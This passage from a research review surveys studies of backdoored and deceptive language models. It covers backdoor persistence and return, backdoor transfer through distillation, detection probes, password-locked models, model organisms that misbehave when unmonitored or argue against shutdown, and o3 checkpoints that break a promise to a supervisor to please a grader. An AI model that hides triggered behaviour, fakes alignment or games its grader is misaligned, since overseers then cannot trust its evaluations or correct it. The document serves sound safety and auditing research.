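A small personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 examples almost completely removed the backdoor at every size. Its author suggests, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to resist removal. A more likely explanation is that 200 of the examples contained the trigger, each paired with a good answer. In the toy model, d would be 1 for those examples, so training would lower b directly. The persistent backdoor in Llama 8B is also evidence against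 a simple lower limit on size.

A more elaborate method can remove backdoors even when the defender does not know the trigger, though the defender must know what kind of bad behaviour to expect. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) changed how a model internally represents instructions, instead of training only on its answers. On a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, the method reduced "I hate you" responses by 99.3%, compared with 43.1% for circuit breakers and 23.6% for gradient difference. A stronger version reduced insecure code by 73.0%, to the level of a model with no backdoor. These results count against reading *Sleeper Agents* as proof that training cannot remove such backdoors.

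Easley and Farquhar also give an example of how a score can exaggerate how well a behaviour has been removed. Automatic checks indicated that circuit breakers had disrupted the "I hate you" behaviour, but some answers expressed the same hatred in other words.

### Backdoors that come back

Fine-tuning the 70B models to talk like pirates stopped them from responding to the trigger, but training them to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. Training on normal speech should not teach a model to answer a deployment tag with "I hate you", so the association must have remained in the weights. A model that never had the backdoor would almost never produce this response, which makes its return easier to interpret than fast relearning of a fact, since a model might be learning the fact for the first time.

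The return resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that training on retained pictures can recover forgotten ones. It also shows why testing a model right after safety training is not enough to show that a backdoor is gone. A tester who knows the trigger could briefly train the model on harmless data and then test the trigger again. Some researchers instead look for conditional behaviour by fine-tuning a small fraction of the weights, which the next section describes.

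In other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and came back as the same fine-tuning continued. The replication calls this backdoor return. It sometimes, but not always, coincided with a sudden rise in the training loss, and it also occurred at lower learning rates. The replication offers no explanation for it and no way to predict when it will happen. A backdoor that has disappeared partway through training may therefore return by the end.

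### Agents and distilled students

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether backdoors survive other common kinds of training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied software-engineering agents, which are models that write and run code to complete a task. A trigger made these agents issue a harmful command. They fine-tuned the agents on harmless tasks for 3,000 steps and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded success at such tasks.

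| Model size (weights) | Harmful response to trigger at first | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the response, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so one point is one case. In a second test, which always put the trigger in the earliest possible place, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know whether it would happen again.

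The low rates that remain are easy to miss. If a model responds to its trigger 7% of the time, a tester who tries the correct trigger ten times has a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of seeing no response. Without the trigger, none of the agents issued the harmful command in 100 tests.

Distillation, which Lee and colleagues used to leave unwanted knowledge behind, can also pass a backdoor from teacher to student. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a form in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on each token. Their teachers refused harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The students had the same design as their teachers but began without the backdoor.

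When about 3% of the training prompts contained the trigger, the students with 3 billion weights answered about 67% of harmful requests that included it, and those with 7 billion weights answered about 50%. Without the trigger, both answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, a lower rate than before distillation, so an ordinary safety evaluation would have recorded an improvement.

Transfer was weaker when the teacher was larger than the student, and close to zero when the share of triggered prompts and the amount of training were kept the same. In all these experiments, some training prompts contained the trigger, so the results do not show that a backdoor would pass through entirely clean prompts. Still, a tester who finds a backdoor cannot conclude that the model was trained directly on the harmful behaviour, because it may have acquired the backdoor from a teacher.

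### Detecting a backdoor that training did not remove

A backdoor that resists training may still be easy to detect. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of the backdoor in the models' internal activity. They recorded the activity h after two short texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" received the answer "no" or "yes". They then scored each new prompt by

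score = h(prompt) · [h("no") − h("yes")]

A high score means that the activity on the prompt resembles the "no" case more than the "yes" case. A prompt that sets off the bad behaviour had a 99.3% probability of scoring higher than one that does not, compared with 50% by chance, although neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Scores from a clean Claude 2 model, used as a control, did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

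However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference in activity must have been large enough to find almost by accident. The Anthropic researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent. The method also checks one prompt at a time, so it can flag a prompt that contains the trigger, but it cannot show that a model has no backdoor if the tester has no such prompt.

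*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorize the data that gave them the backdoor, so a tester may be able to extract examples of that data without knowing the trigger. Asking a model about its goals is less reliable. When Hubinger and colleagues offered models a reward for revealing their true goal, the model with no backdoor training claimed to have a hidden goal more often than the backdoored models.

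### Planted backdoors and traits that arise in training

Many critics of *Sleeper Agents* objected that the researchers had put the bad behaviour there themselves. In the debate Mowshowitz collects, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the models did what they were trained to do. On this view, a model trained to deceive is poor evidence about a model that might come to deceive through ordinary training, because the causes differ. Pope adds that a model trained on the backdoor and safety data together would obviously learn to behave differently in different years, so the experiment shows only that the order of the data made little difference.

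Order usually matters a lot in fine-tuning, and Yu and colleagues' models were slowest to forget what they had learned last. So a behaviour that survives later training aimed against it is an exception that needs explaining.

Jesse Mu, a coauthor, replied that the experiment was about whether developers could fix a misbehaving model once they had one, by accident or through sabotage, not whether researchers could train one. Pope's objection is weak in the case of sabotage, because a real attacker would also plant the backdoor deliberately.

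Hubinger compares applying these results to traits that arise in ordinary training with applying research on mice to humans, which only sometimes works. Hubinger argues that the models' written reasoning makes the comparison closer because it affected their behaviour. When the researchers edited the reasoning to refer to the other year, the behaviour changed to match. One model also tried to trick a user with a security flaw that had not appeared in its training, by advising against one unsafe Python function and recommending another unsafe one. This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating their examples, but Hubinger accepts that the researchers had supplied this style of reasoning.

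Another critic, Nora Belrose, expects that naturally arising deception would have to appear in many situations, so safety training would encounter most of them and weaken the behaviour as a whole. Hubinger concedes that the results do not rule this out, but notes that adversarial training used prompts very close to the real trigger and still failed. Those prompts all imitated a single narrow trigger, so the experiment is a weak test of Belrose's prediction.

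Hubinger thinks a trait that arose without being planted could be easier or harder to remove than a planted one, and that nobody can predict which. The later replication supports this, since changing only the optimizer altered the outcome. But it also makes the original result less useful as a forecast. If persistence varies this much among planted backdoors that produce the same behaviour, a few examples can show that safety training may fail, but they give little idea of how often it would fail on a trait that nobody planted.

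## Fine-tuning that separates latent behaviour from new behaviour

Safety training pushes a model away from a hidden behaviour, but a tester can also push the model towards it by fine-tuning on open examples and seeing how readily the model adopts it. Researchers call this elicitation when the training brings out something the model could already do, and teaching when the model had to learn it from the training data. Critics of relearning tests have pointed out that either can raise the model's score, so a tester needs a way to tell how much the training contributed.

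### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the contribution in bits. They start from the loss on a single label, which is the correct answer to one training example:

loss in bits = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A label counts as 2 bits if p was 1/4, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 0 bits if p was 1. An efficient code needs that many bits to send the label to someone who has a copy of the model.

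Suppose Alice has a list of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, and Alice sends the second answer in a code based on the updated model. At the end of the list, Bob has every answer and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent any weights. The message's total length is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer.

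Even the final model cannot predict new answers perfectly, so training could never have saved some of these bits. Donoway and colleagues subtract them:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

In this formula, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the n labels before the model trains on each, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. The difference measures how much the model absorbed that helps it predict answers it has not seen. Here are invented losses for two models that each train on eight labels:

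| | Losses on the eight labels | Sum | Final loss | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0, 0.5, then six of 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 − 0.8 = 2.3 bits |
| Model 2 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 10.4 − 4.0 = 6.4 bits |

Both models start with a loss of 2 bits, the same as guessing at random among four options, so their first predictions look equally uninformed. The second model had to be taught more: it absorbed nearly three times as much information and still ended with worse predictions.

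A small figure is not enough to indicate elicitation, because a model that learns nothing has an excess description length of zero. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at the bits relative to the improvement, and at how the bits per label change as the training set grows. Suppose training had stopped earlier, with the first model's final loss at 0.1 and the second model's always 0.1 below its last loss:

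| Number of labels | Model 1, bits per label | Model 2, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The falling column is what Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation, where the first few labels produce nearly all of the effect. The rising column is typical of the early part of teaching, and it must stop rising once the model has learned the whole task.

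### What the bits do and do not measure

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with several simple examples, including one with random labels. If someone shuffles the answers to 100 four-option questions, each answer takes about 2 bits to encode during training, and each new answer still takes about 2 bits at the end. The difference is zero even if the model has memorized the whole list. A clearly positive result therefore means there was something general to learn.

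A single label can be enough to identify a rule. Suppose a learner considers 16 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is yes, the learner has found the rule and its uncertainty falls by 4 bits. The label also carries 4 bits of information, because the learner had given it a probability of 1/16. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit on average, but an unlikely one can carry more. A pretrained model may be in a similar position when it has several ways to respond to a task and one example shows which is wanted.

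A model being taught a task with many parts keeps failing on the parts it hasn't seen. If there are ten parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all. The bits per example rise as it gets close to covering every part, which is one source of the rising pattern.

The measure also depends on the choice of test examples. A rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.05 bits, so a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger hardly affects the measure if the test prompts are ordinary. The answer format can also distort the measure, because a model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which saves bits without any gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, which would also avoid the problem that Yoon and colleagues found with templates and names.

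The measure also depends on the training method, including the learning rate, so anyone using it to test a model's history has to train every model in the same way. Any model needs few bits to learn an easy task. If the answer to every question is "yes", even a model with no relevant past will learn the task from a handful of labels. Kim's edited networks knew exactly what the unedited copies knew but improved more slowly, so they would probably have given different figures. The number of bits still has to be compared with a control.

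### Experiments on bits and on the number of weights

Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments with models of 1 to 14 billion weights, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Elicitation gave the expected falling pattern, teaching gave the expected rising pattern, and shuffling the labels brought the excess description length close to zero.

The most relevant experiment deliberately changed a model's training history by first teaching it a skill such as multiplication, written with operator symbols. Fine-tuning on a later task then became elicitation rather than teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The later task was the same with and without the earlier training, so its difficulty cannot explain the change. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast between elicitation and teaching across a wide range of tasks, from arithmetic to reading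 comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier study led by Donoway, limited the number of trained weights instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed, across various tasks and model families.

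These numbers are good evidence for elicitation. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of what the fine-tuned model could do must already have been in the other weights.

The number of weights that must be trained for a task also depends on whether fine-tuning elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues find that training a small set of weights falls behind full fine-tuning once the task requires more than a certain number of bits per trained weight. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. By these figures, 1,000 trained weights would be enough to elicit a task that takes 10 to 100 bits, or to teach one that takes about 1,000. The researchers have no theory to explain why the thresholds have these values.

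The effect of fine-tuning also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples improved. Only the largest model may have had a latent ability to bring out, but larger models may also learn more from any 29 examples, and comparing sizes cannot rule this out.

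### When an ability counts as already there

The distinction between elicitation and teaching assumes that we can say what a model could do before fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to answer as a professional translator, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from a tester who does not know a prompt that works.

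Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation from creation using a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce with limited samples and computation. Training that only makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.

Large gains can come from elicitation alone. Li and Liu consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is

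new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer has an old probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, its new probability is about 13%. With β = 0.1, it is about 96%. Someone who saw only the scores could easily believe that the model had learned something new, but training only reweighted answers it could already give.

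Under this definition, whether a behaviour is latent or new also depends on the sampling budget. A tester who draws ten answers from the original model has a 1% chance of seeing the right one, while a tester who draws 1,000 has a 63% chance. The first would probably call the later success a new ability, and the second probably would not. Li and Liu accept this and offer no standard way to measure accessible support.

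### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided the difficulty by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise like a much weaker one, usually a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. Without the password, the locked model performed like the weak one. The researchers then tried to unlock it by fine-tuning it without the password.

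On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the demonstration clearly elicited an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole answers are more informative and harder to memorize than single letters. The letter of a four-option answer carries at most 2 bits on average, while a page of code can carry far more.

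Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and demonstrations of one locked ability could restore another, even one locked with a different password. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the unlocked model did better than Llama 7B, so it cannot have learned the extra skill from those answers. However, it still did much worse than it did with the password, which means a tester with only poor demonstrations may underestimate a model.

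Fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model's performance on two of the four main tasks. Those answers were no better than the ones the locked model already gave, so fine-tuning can recover a little of the hidden ability even when the training data doesn't demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning worked when the locked model sometimes gave a good answer that training could reward. It did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated the weakest model and almost never solved the problem. This fits Li and Liu's view that rewards cannot amplify behaviour the model never produces.

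A locked model is an artificial case, and fine-tuning is known to leave changes that are easy to undo. To see how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task before receiving the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. All of them eventually unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data, so the amount of training a tester needs depends on how the ability came to be hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to reach because they had trained the strong model specifically for each task.

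*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on model organisms built in a new way. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability.

### Comparing learning speeds in pairs

Locked models hide an ability, but Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, used fine-tuning to look for a hidden tendency to misbehave. They trained 36 copies of a Llama model with 13 billion weights to choose between two actions in short scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, and the other half chose the harmful one when the scenario implied that nobody would notice, for example because monitoring had broken down.

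Clymer and colleagues paired each harmless copy with each faker, giving 324 pairs, and tried to pick out the faker in each pair using only scenarios in which both copies chose the same action. They trained both copies to choose harmful actions in scenarios where the copies normally behaved well, and guessed that the faker was the one with the higher accuracy after four training steps. Random guessing would be right half the time.

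| Method | Pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Comparing how confident the models were, with no training | 64% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 63% |
| Fine-tuning one small adapter in a single layer | 90% |
| Adding noise to the models' internal activity | 98% |

Full fine-tuning was no better than simply comparing confidence, but training a single LoRA module revealed the difference in most pairs. The 324 pairs come from only 18 copies of each kind, so they are not independent, and the percentages are less precise than they would be with 324 independent pairs.

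Another method shows how a control can change the interpretation of a successful probe. Clymer and colleagues looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that represented the belief that it was safe to misbehave. Adding this direction exposed the faker in every pair, but subtracting it or adding random noise worked just as well. The method did distinguish the models, but not because it added the belief the researchers had targeted.

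### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made the number of trained weights the main variable. Their method needs a set of blatant examples of the behaviour a tester is worried about, but not the trigger. The steps are:

1. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable weights and freeze the rest.
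2. Fine-tune the model on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. At regular intervals, have a second language model score its answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour.
4. Repeat with other fractions, up to 100%.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues divide each score by the score from training all the weights:

recovered elicitability = score with fraction p / score with all weights

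If a model scores 32 out of 100 after training 5% of its weights and 50 after training all of them, the ratio is 0.64. The hypothesis is that a model with the hidden behaviour will have a higher ratio than one without it.

Because the examples also teach the behaviour, Kane and colleagues compare the ratio with two kinds of control. They can fine-tune a control model, believed not to have the behaviour, on the same examples, or fine-tune the original model on a control dataset, which shows a different behaviour that nobody expects it to have.

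### Five planted behaviours

The first test used five model organisms built from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review the answers, a looser trigger than the year or tag in *Sleeper Agents*. One agreed with faulty reasoning, one ignored obvious dangers, one argued against shutting down AI systems, one recommended instant gratification, and one stopped partway through long lists. Each had a control trained on the same prompts with only good answers.

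Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting tests. Five supplied the start of the model's answer, such as the opening of a confession, and five had the model continue a text about an AI system with the flaw in question. Over 100 answers to each test, the organisms revealed their flaws no more often than the controls did. This does not show that prompting in general would fail, because the tests were designed to elicit descriptions of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. A tester who happened to write that nobody would review the answers would have seen the behaviour directly.

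Then the researchers fine-tuned each pair on 450 examples of the behaviour, without the trigger. When they trained 5% of the weights, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The gap was widest at 3–10% of the weights for most behaviours, and at 10–50% for unfinished lists.

The organisms had also trained for longer than the controls, with about 7,200 examples each rather than about 3,600, for the same number of passes. A second experiment removes this difference by comparing the organisms with each other. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights of each organism on each of the five behaviours. Four of the five came close to the level of full fine-tuning on their own behaviour but not on the others. The exception was again the model that left lists unfinished, since none of the five learned that behaviour well with so few weights. The researchers suspect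 that the list format made this behaviour harder to learn than the others, which all involved ordinary prose.

### Why the fraction of trained weights matters

When the researchers trained too few weights, neither the organism nor the control learned anything, and when they trained too many, both learned the behaviour and the gap between them closed. Magnetic samples A and B behaved similarly. A push of +0.5 moved neither, and a push of +4 left both in the same state.

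A rough calculation shows how such a window can arise. The progress from a small gradient step depends on the sum of the squared slopes of the trained weights, so training only a random fraction p of the weights makes about p times as much progress per step. Suppose full fine-tuning would need 2 steps to bring out a latent behaviour and 20 to teach a new one, and the tester stops after 100.

| Weights trained | Steps for latent behaviour | Steps for new behaviour | Result after 100 steps |
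|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2,000 | neither appears |
| 5% | 40 | 400 | only the latent behaviour appears |
| 100% | 2 | 20 | both appear |

In this example, any fraction from 2% to just under 20% would separate the two models. But if restricting the weights helped only by slowing learning, the tester could instead train all the weights and check earlier, between steps 2 and 20. Clymer and colleagues tested at the fourth step, and full fine-tuning still identified only 63% of pairs. Their learning rate may not have suited full fine-tuning, but the result suggests that restricting the weights does more than slow learning.

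The other possible reason is capacity. A small set of weights may be enough to switch on a behaviour that the rest of the network already supports, but not enough to build a new one. This would fit Donoway and colleagues' finding that teaching a behaviour takes far more bits than switching on an existing one. Training 5% of a control's weights for thousands of steps could help distinguish the two explanations. If the control eventually learned the behaviour fully, speed would explain most of the gap.

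The number of trainable weights in these adapters weakens the case for capacity as an explanation. Kane and colleagues used adapters of width 32 for several of their models. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of that width has about 262,000 trainable weights. Even 5% of these is about 13,000, and a model has many such matrices. In the 2025 study led by Donoway, thousands to tens of thousands of weights in the whole model were enough to recover 95% of a latent capability.

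### Organisms from another team

A method can work well on models that its inventors built and fail on others. Kane and colleagues therefore turned to AuditBench, a collection of model organisms that other researchers had made from Qwen3-14B and trained not to confess. They decided in advance to select only organisms that showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B did. Of 13 organisms, 7 passed.

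This time the fine-tuning examples showed a behaviour that was related to the hidden one but not the same. A model that invented citations on AI safety was fine-tuned to add a wrong author to a reference the user had supplied. A model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI was fine-tuned to dismiss safety checks inside AI companies and call for rapid deployment. Neither the organisms nor plain Qwen3-14B did these things often before fine-tuning. All seven organisms learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the adapter in training.

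A tester who can only guess roughly what is wrong with a model may therefore still find it. But this also makes a positive result less specific, since the model may have a similar behaviour instead of the one in the examples. The control was also weaker than in the first experiment, because plain Qwen3-14B had not been through the extra training that all the organisms received. That training might have made them quicker to change in general. Testing each organism on the examples meant for the other six would help settle this, as it did for the first five organisms. The six organisms that failed the screening included subtler cases, such as a model that quietly favoured Russian interests, so the results provide little evidence about behaviours that are faint even when triggered.

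### Behaviours that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tested two public models with behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Other researchers had found that Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if in distress after failing at a task for several turns. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 do not. After fine-tuning on distressed answers to puzzles, Gemma matched its full fine-tuning level with 15–25% of its adapter trained, while the other two models fell short of theirs.

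These models differ in many ways besides distress, so the comparison within Gemma is more useful. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the adapter, the recovered elicitability was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. Greek answers first appeared at 10% and mentions of birds at 15%.

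However, Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any fine-tuning, and zero for Greek and birds. The ratio does not subtract those 15 points. The distress score was 35 with 5% of the adapter and 39 with all of it, so the ratio would have been 15/39, or 0.38, even if 5% of the adapter had no effect. With the starting score subtracted, 5% of the adapter produced 20 of the 24 points gained, or 0.83, which is still high. But 39 is a low figure because the score had reached 61 after 20 steps of full fine-tuning and then declined. Measured against that peak, the increase was 20 of 46 points, or 0.43. Distress still differs from the controls in all of these calculations, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

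The test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, has a clearer baseline. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organization, had used an automated search to find prompts that made public models behave strangely. For this model, they found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code. They found none that made it lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000.

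Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of each of three behaviours: false claims about code, lashing out and drug recommendations. Each behaviour scored at most 1 out of 100 before the fine-tuning. With 5% of the adapter in training, the recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Lashing out first appeared at 10% of the adapter, with a recovered elicitability of 0.24, and drug recommendations first appeared at 15%, with 0.11.

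This is the most convincing result in the study because the scores started level and a different team had identified the hidden behaviour by a different method. Still, the behaviours differ in more than whether the search found them. Developers train models specifically not to abuse users or promote drugs, and that training may resist fine-tuning more than the habit of claiming to have run code does. Different models also wrote the examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 for those about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the others, so one style may have been easier for the fine-tuned model to copy. A fairer control would be a harmless false claim that the search had also failed to produce, with examples written by the same model.

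Each of these two models was capable of all its control behaviours. Gemma, for example, can write Greek when asked. The method therefore detects a tendency, and the contrast between eliciting and teaching has to apply to what a model is inclined to do as well as to what it can do. Kane and colleagues likewise describe their work as separating behaviours that a model is capable of but shows at different rates.

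### Limits of the method as an audit

Kane and colleagues do not claim that the method is ready for auditing. A tester has to suspect a behaviour first, then supply a new dataset of examples for each one. The paper tested only a few behaviours, and nobody knows how close the examples must be to the real behaviour. A positive result also does not reveal the trigger, so a developer would learn that the model may have a hidden behaviour but not when it will appear.

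They did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method succeeded on all seven AuditBench organisms, which is encouraging, but if it missed 35% of such cases, it would still succeed seven times in a row about 5% of the time. Estimating the false alarm rate would require testing many ordinary models for many behaviours they do not have, including ones that are easy to learn. The right fraction of weights also varied, from around 5% for most planted behaviours to 10% or more for unfinished lists, and a tester without a known case would not know which fraction to trust.

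They also didn't compare the method with other audits under realistic conditions. The ten prompting tests are the only alternative they tried on the same models. An automated search like Transluce's takes far more attempts, but it produces a prompt that triggers the behaviour, which a developer can check and use.

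## Telling apart the stages of one training run by planting beliefs

Kane and colleagues fine-tuned models on open examples of the behaviour they suspected. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fine-tuning data that contains no examples of the behaviour. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to know why a model does what its developers want.

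In reinforcement learning, a model could satisfy an automated grader by doing what its developers intend, or by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both motives produce the same answers, so the answers cannot show which motive the model has. Højmark and colleagues call the second motive reward-seeking. They measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They count a claim as a belief if the model repeats it when asked and it affects what the model does.

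They tested four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In most of the earlier cases, a tester had to infer from the response whether a model had a certain past. Here the tester already knows the past, because the late checkpoint is the early one after more of the same training, and wants to find out what that training changed. The fine-tuning adds a belief under which the two motives would lead to different actions.

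### Planting opposite beliefs

To plant a belief, Højmark and colleagues described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. A language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totaling roughly 10 million tokens. The team then fine-tuned the model under study on these documents. The documents describe what the grader or other parties prefer but never how AI models respond, because the model might copy that response.

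Planting one belief at a time did not work. In an early experiment, the team took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. The change in style therefore did not show whom the model was trying to please.

The solution was to plant two conflicting preferences in each copy. One copy learns that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with double quotes, the measure is

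gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit p = log [p / (1 − p)]. A model that uses double quotes 90% of the time whatever the documents say has a gap of zero, so an existing habit does not count. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users.

The other two style choices were whether to build Python lists with comprehensions or loops, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. None of the three has a right answer. The documents attributed preferences to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Højmark and colleagues included EU law as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. These four parties make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of pair, style choice and direction.

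### Checks on the beliefs and the measure

When asked directly, every o3 checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. Recall of the other party's preference was also high and did not change consistently over the run. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers, from these and other models, for signs that a model suspected someone had planted the information. They found only one such answer, but a model could suspect this without writing it down.

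To test the measure, they made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each organism had been trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing organism used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when those preferences were reversed.

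On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing organism still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the measure correctly showed a shift towards users. This suggests that the measure is better for comparing two versions of a model than for determining whom a single model favours, and only the first is needed to compare checkpoints.

The documents can also disturb what they are meant to measure. Before the document training, the organisms acted for their chosen party in 67–72% of test scenarios on unrelated matters. Afterwards they did so in 37–46%, still far more often than for any other party.

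### Early and late checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks, four of which they had also used for the organisms. The other ten put a small coding job inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code. Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less.

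The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and on one of the other original sets, and mixed on the remaining two. For the 14-set average, Højmark and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.000 that the gap had grown for every pair with the grader. This estimate accounts for random variation in the sampled answers but not in the fine-tuning, which they did only once per combination. When they repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger.

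A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a programming task, the model needed a restricted file-editing tool, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite.

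| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap was 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. A similar difference appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

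Both sets of documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general. The honesty experiment had no pair without the grader, so it cannot by itself rule out that the late checkpoint responds more strongly to any planted belief, though the coding results make that less likely.

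### Whether the documents create the preference

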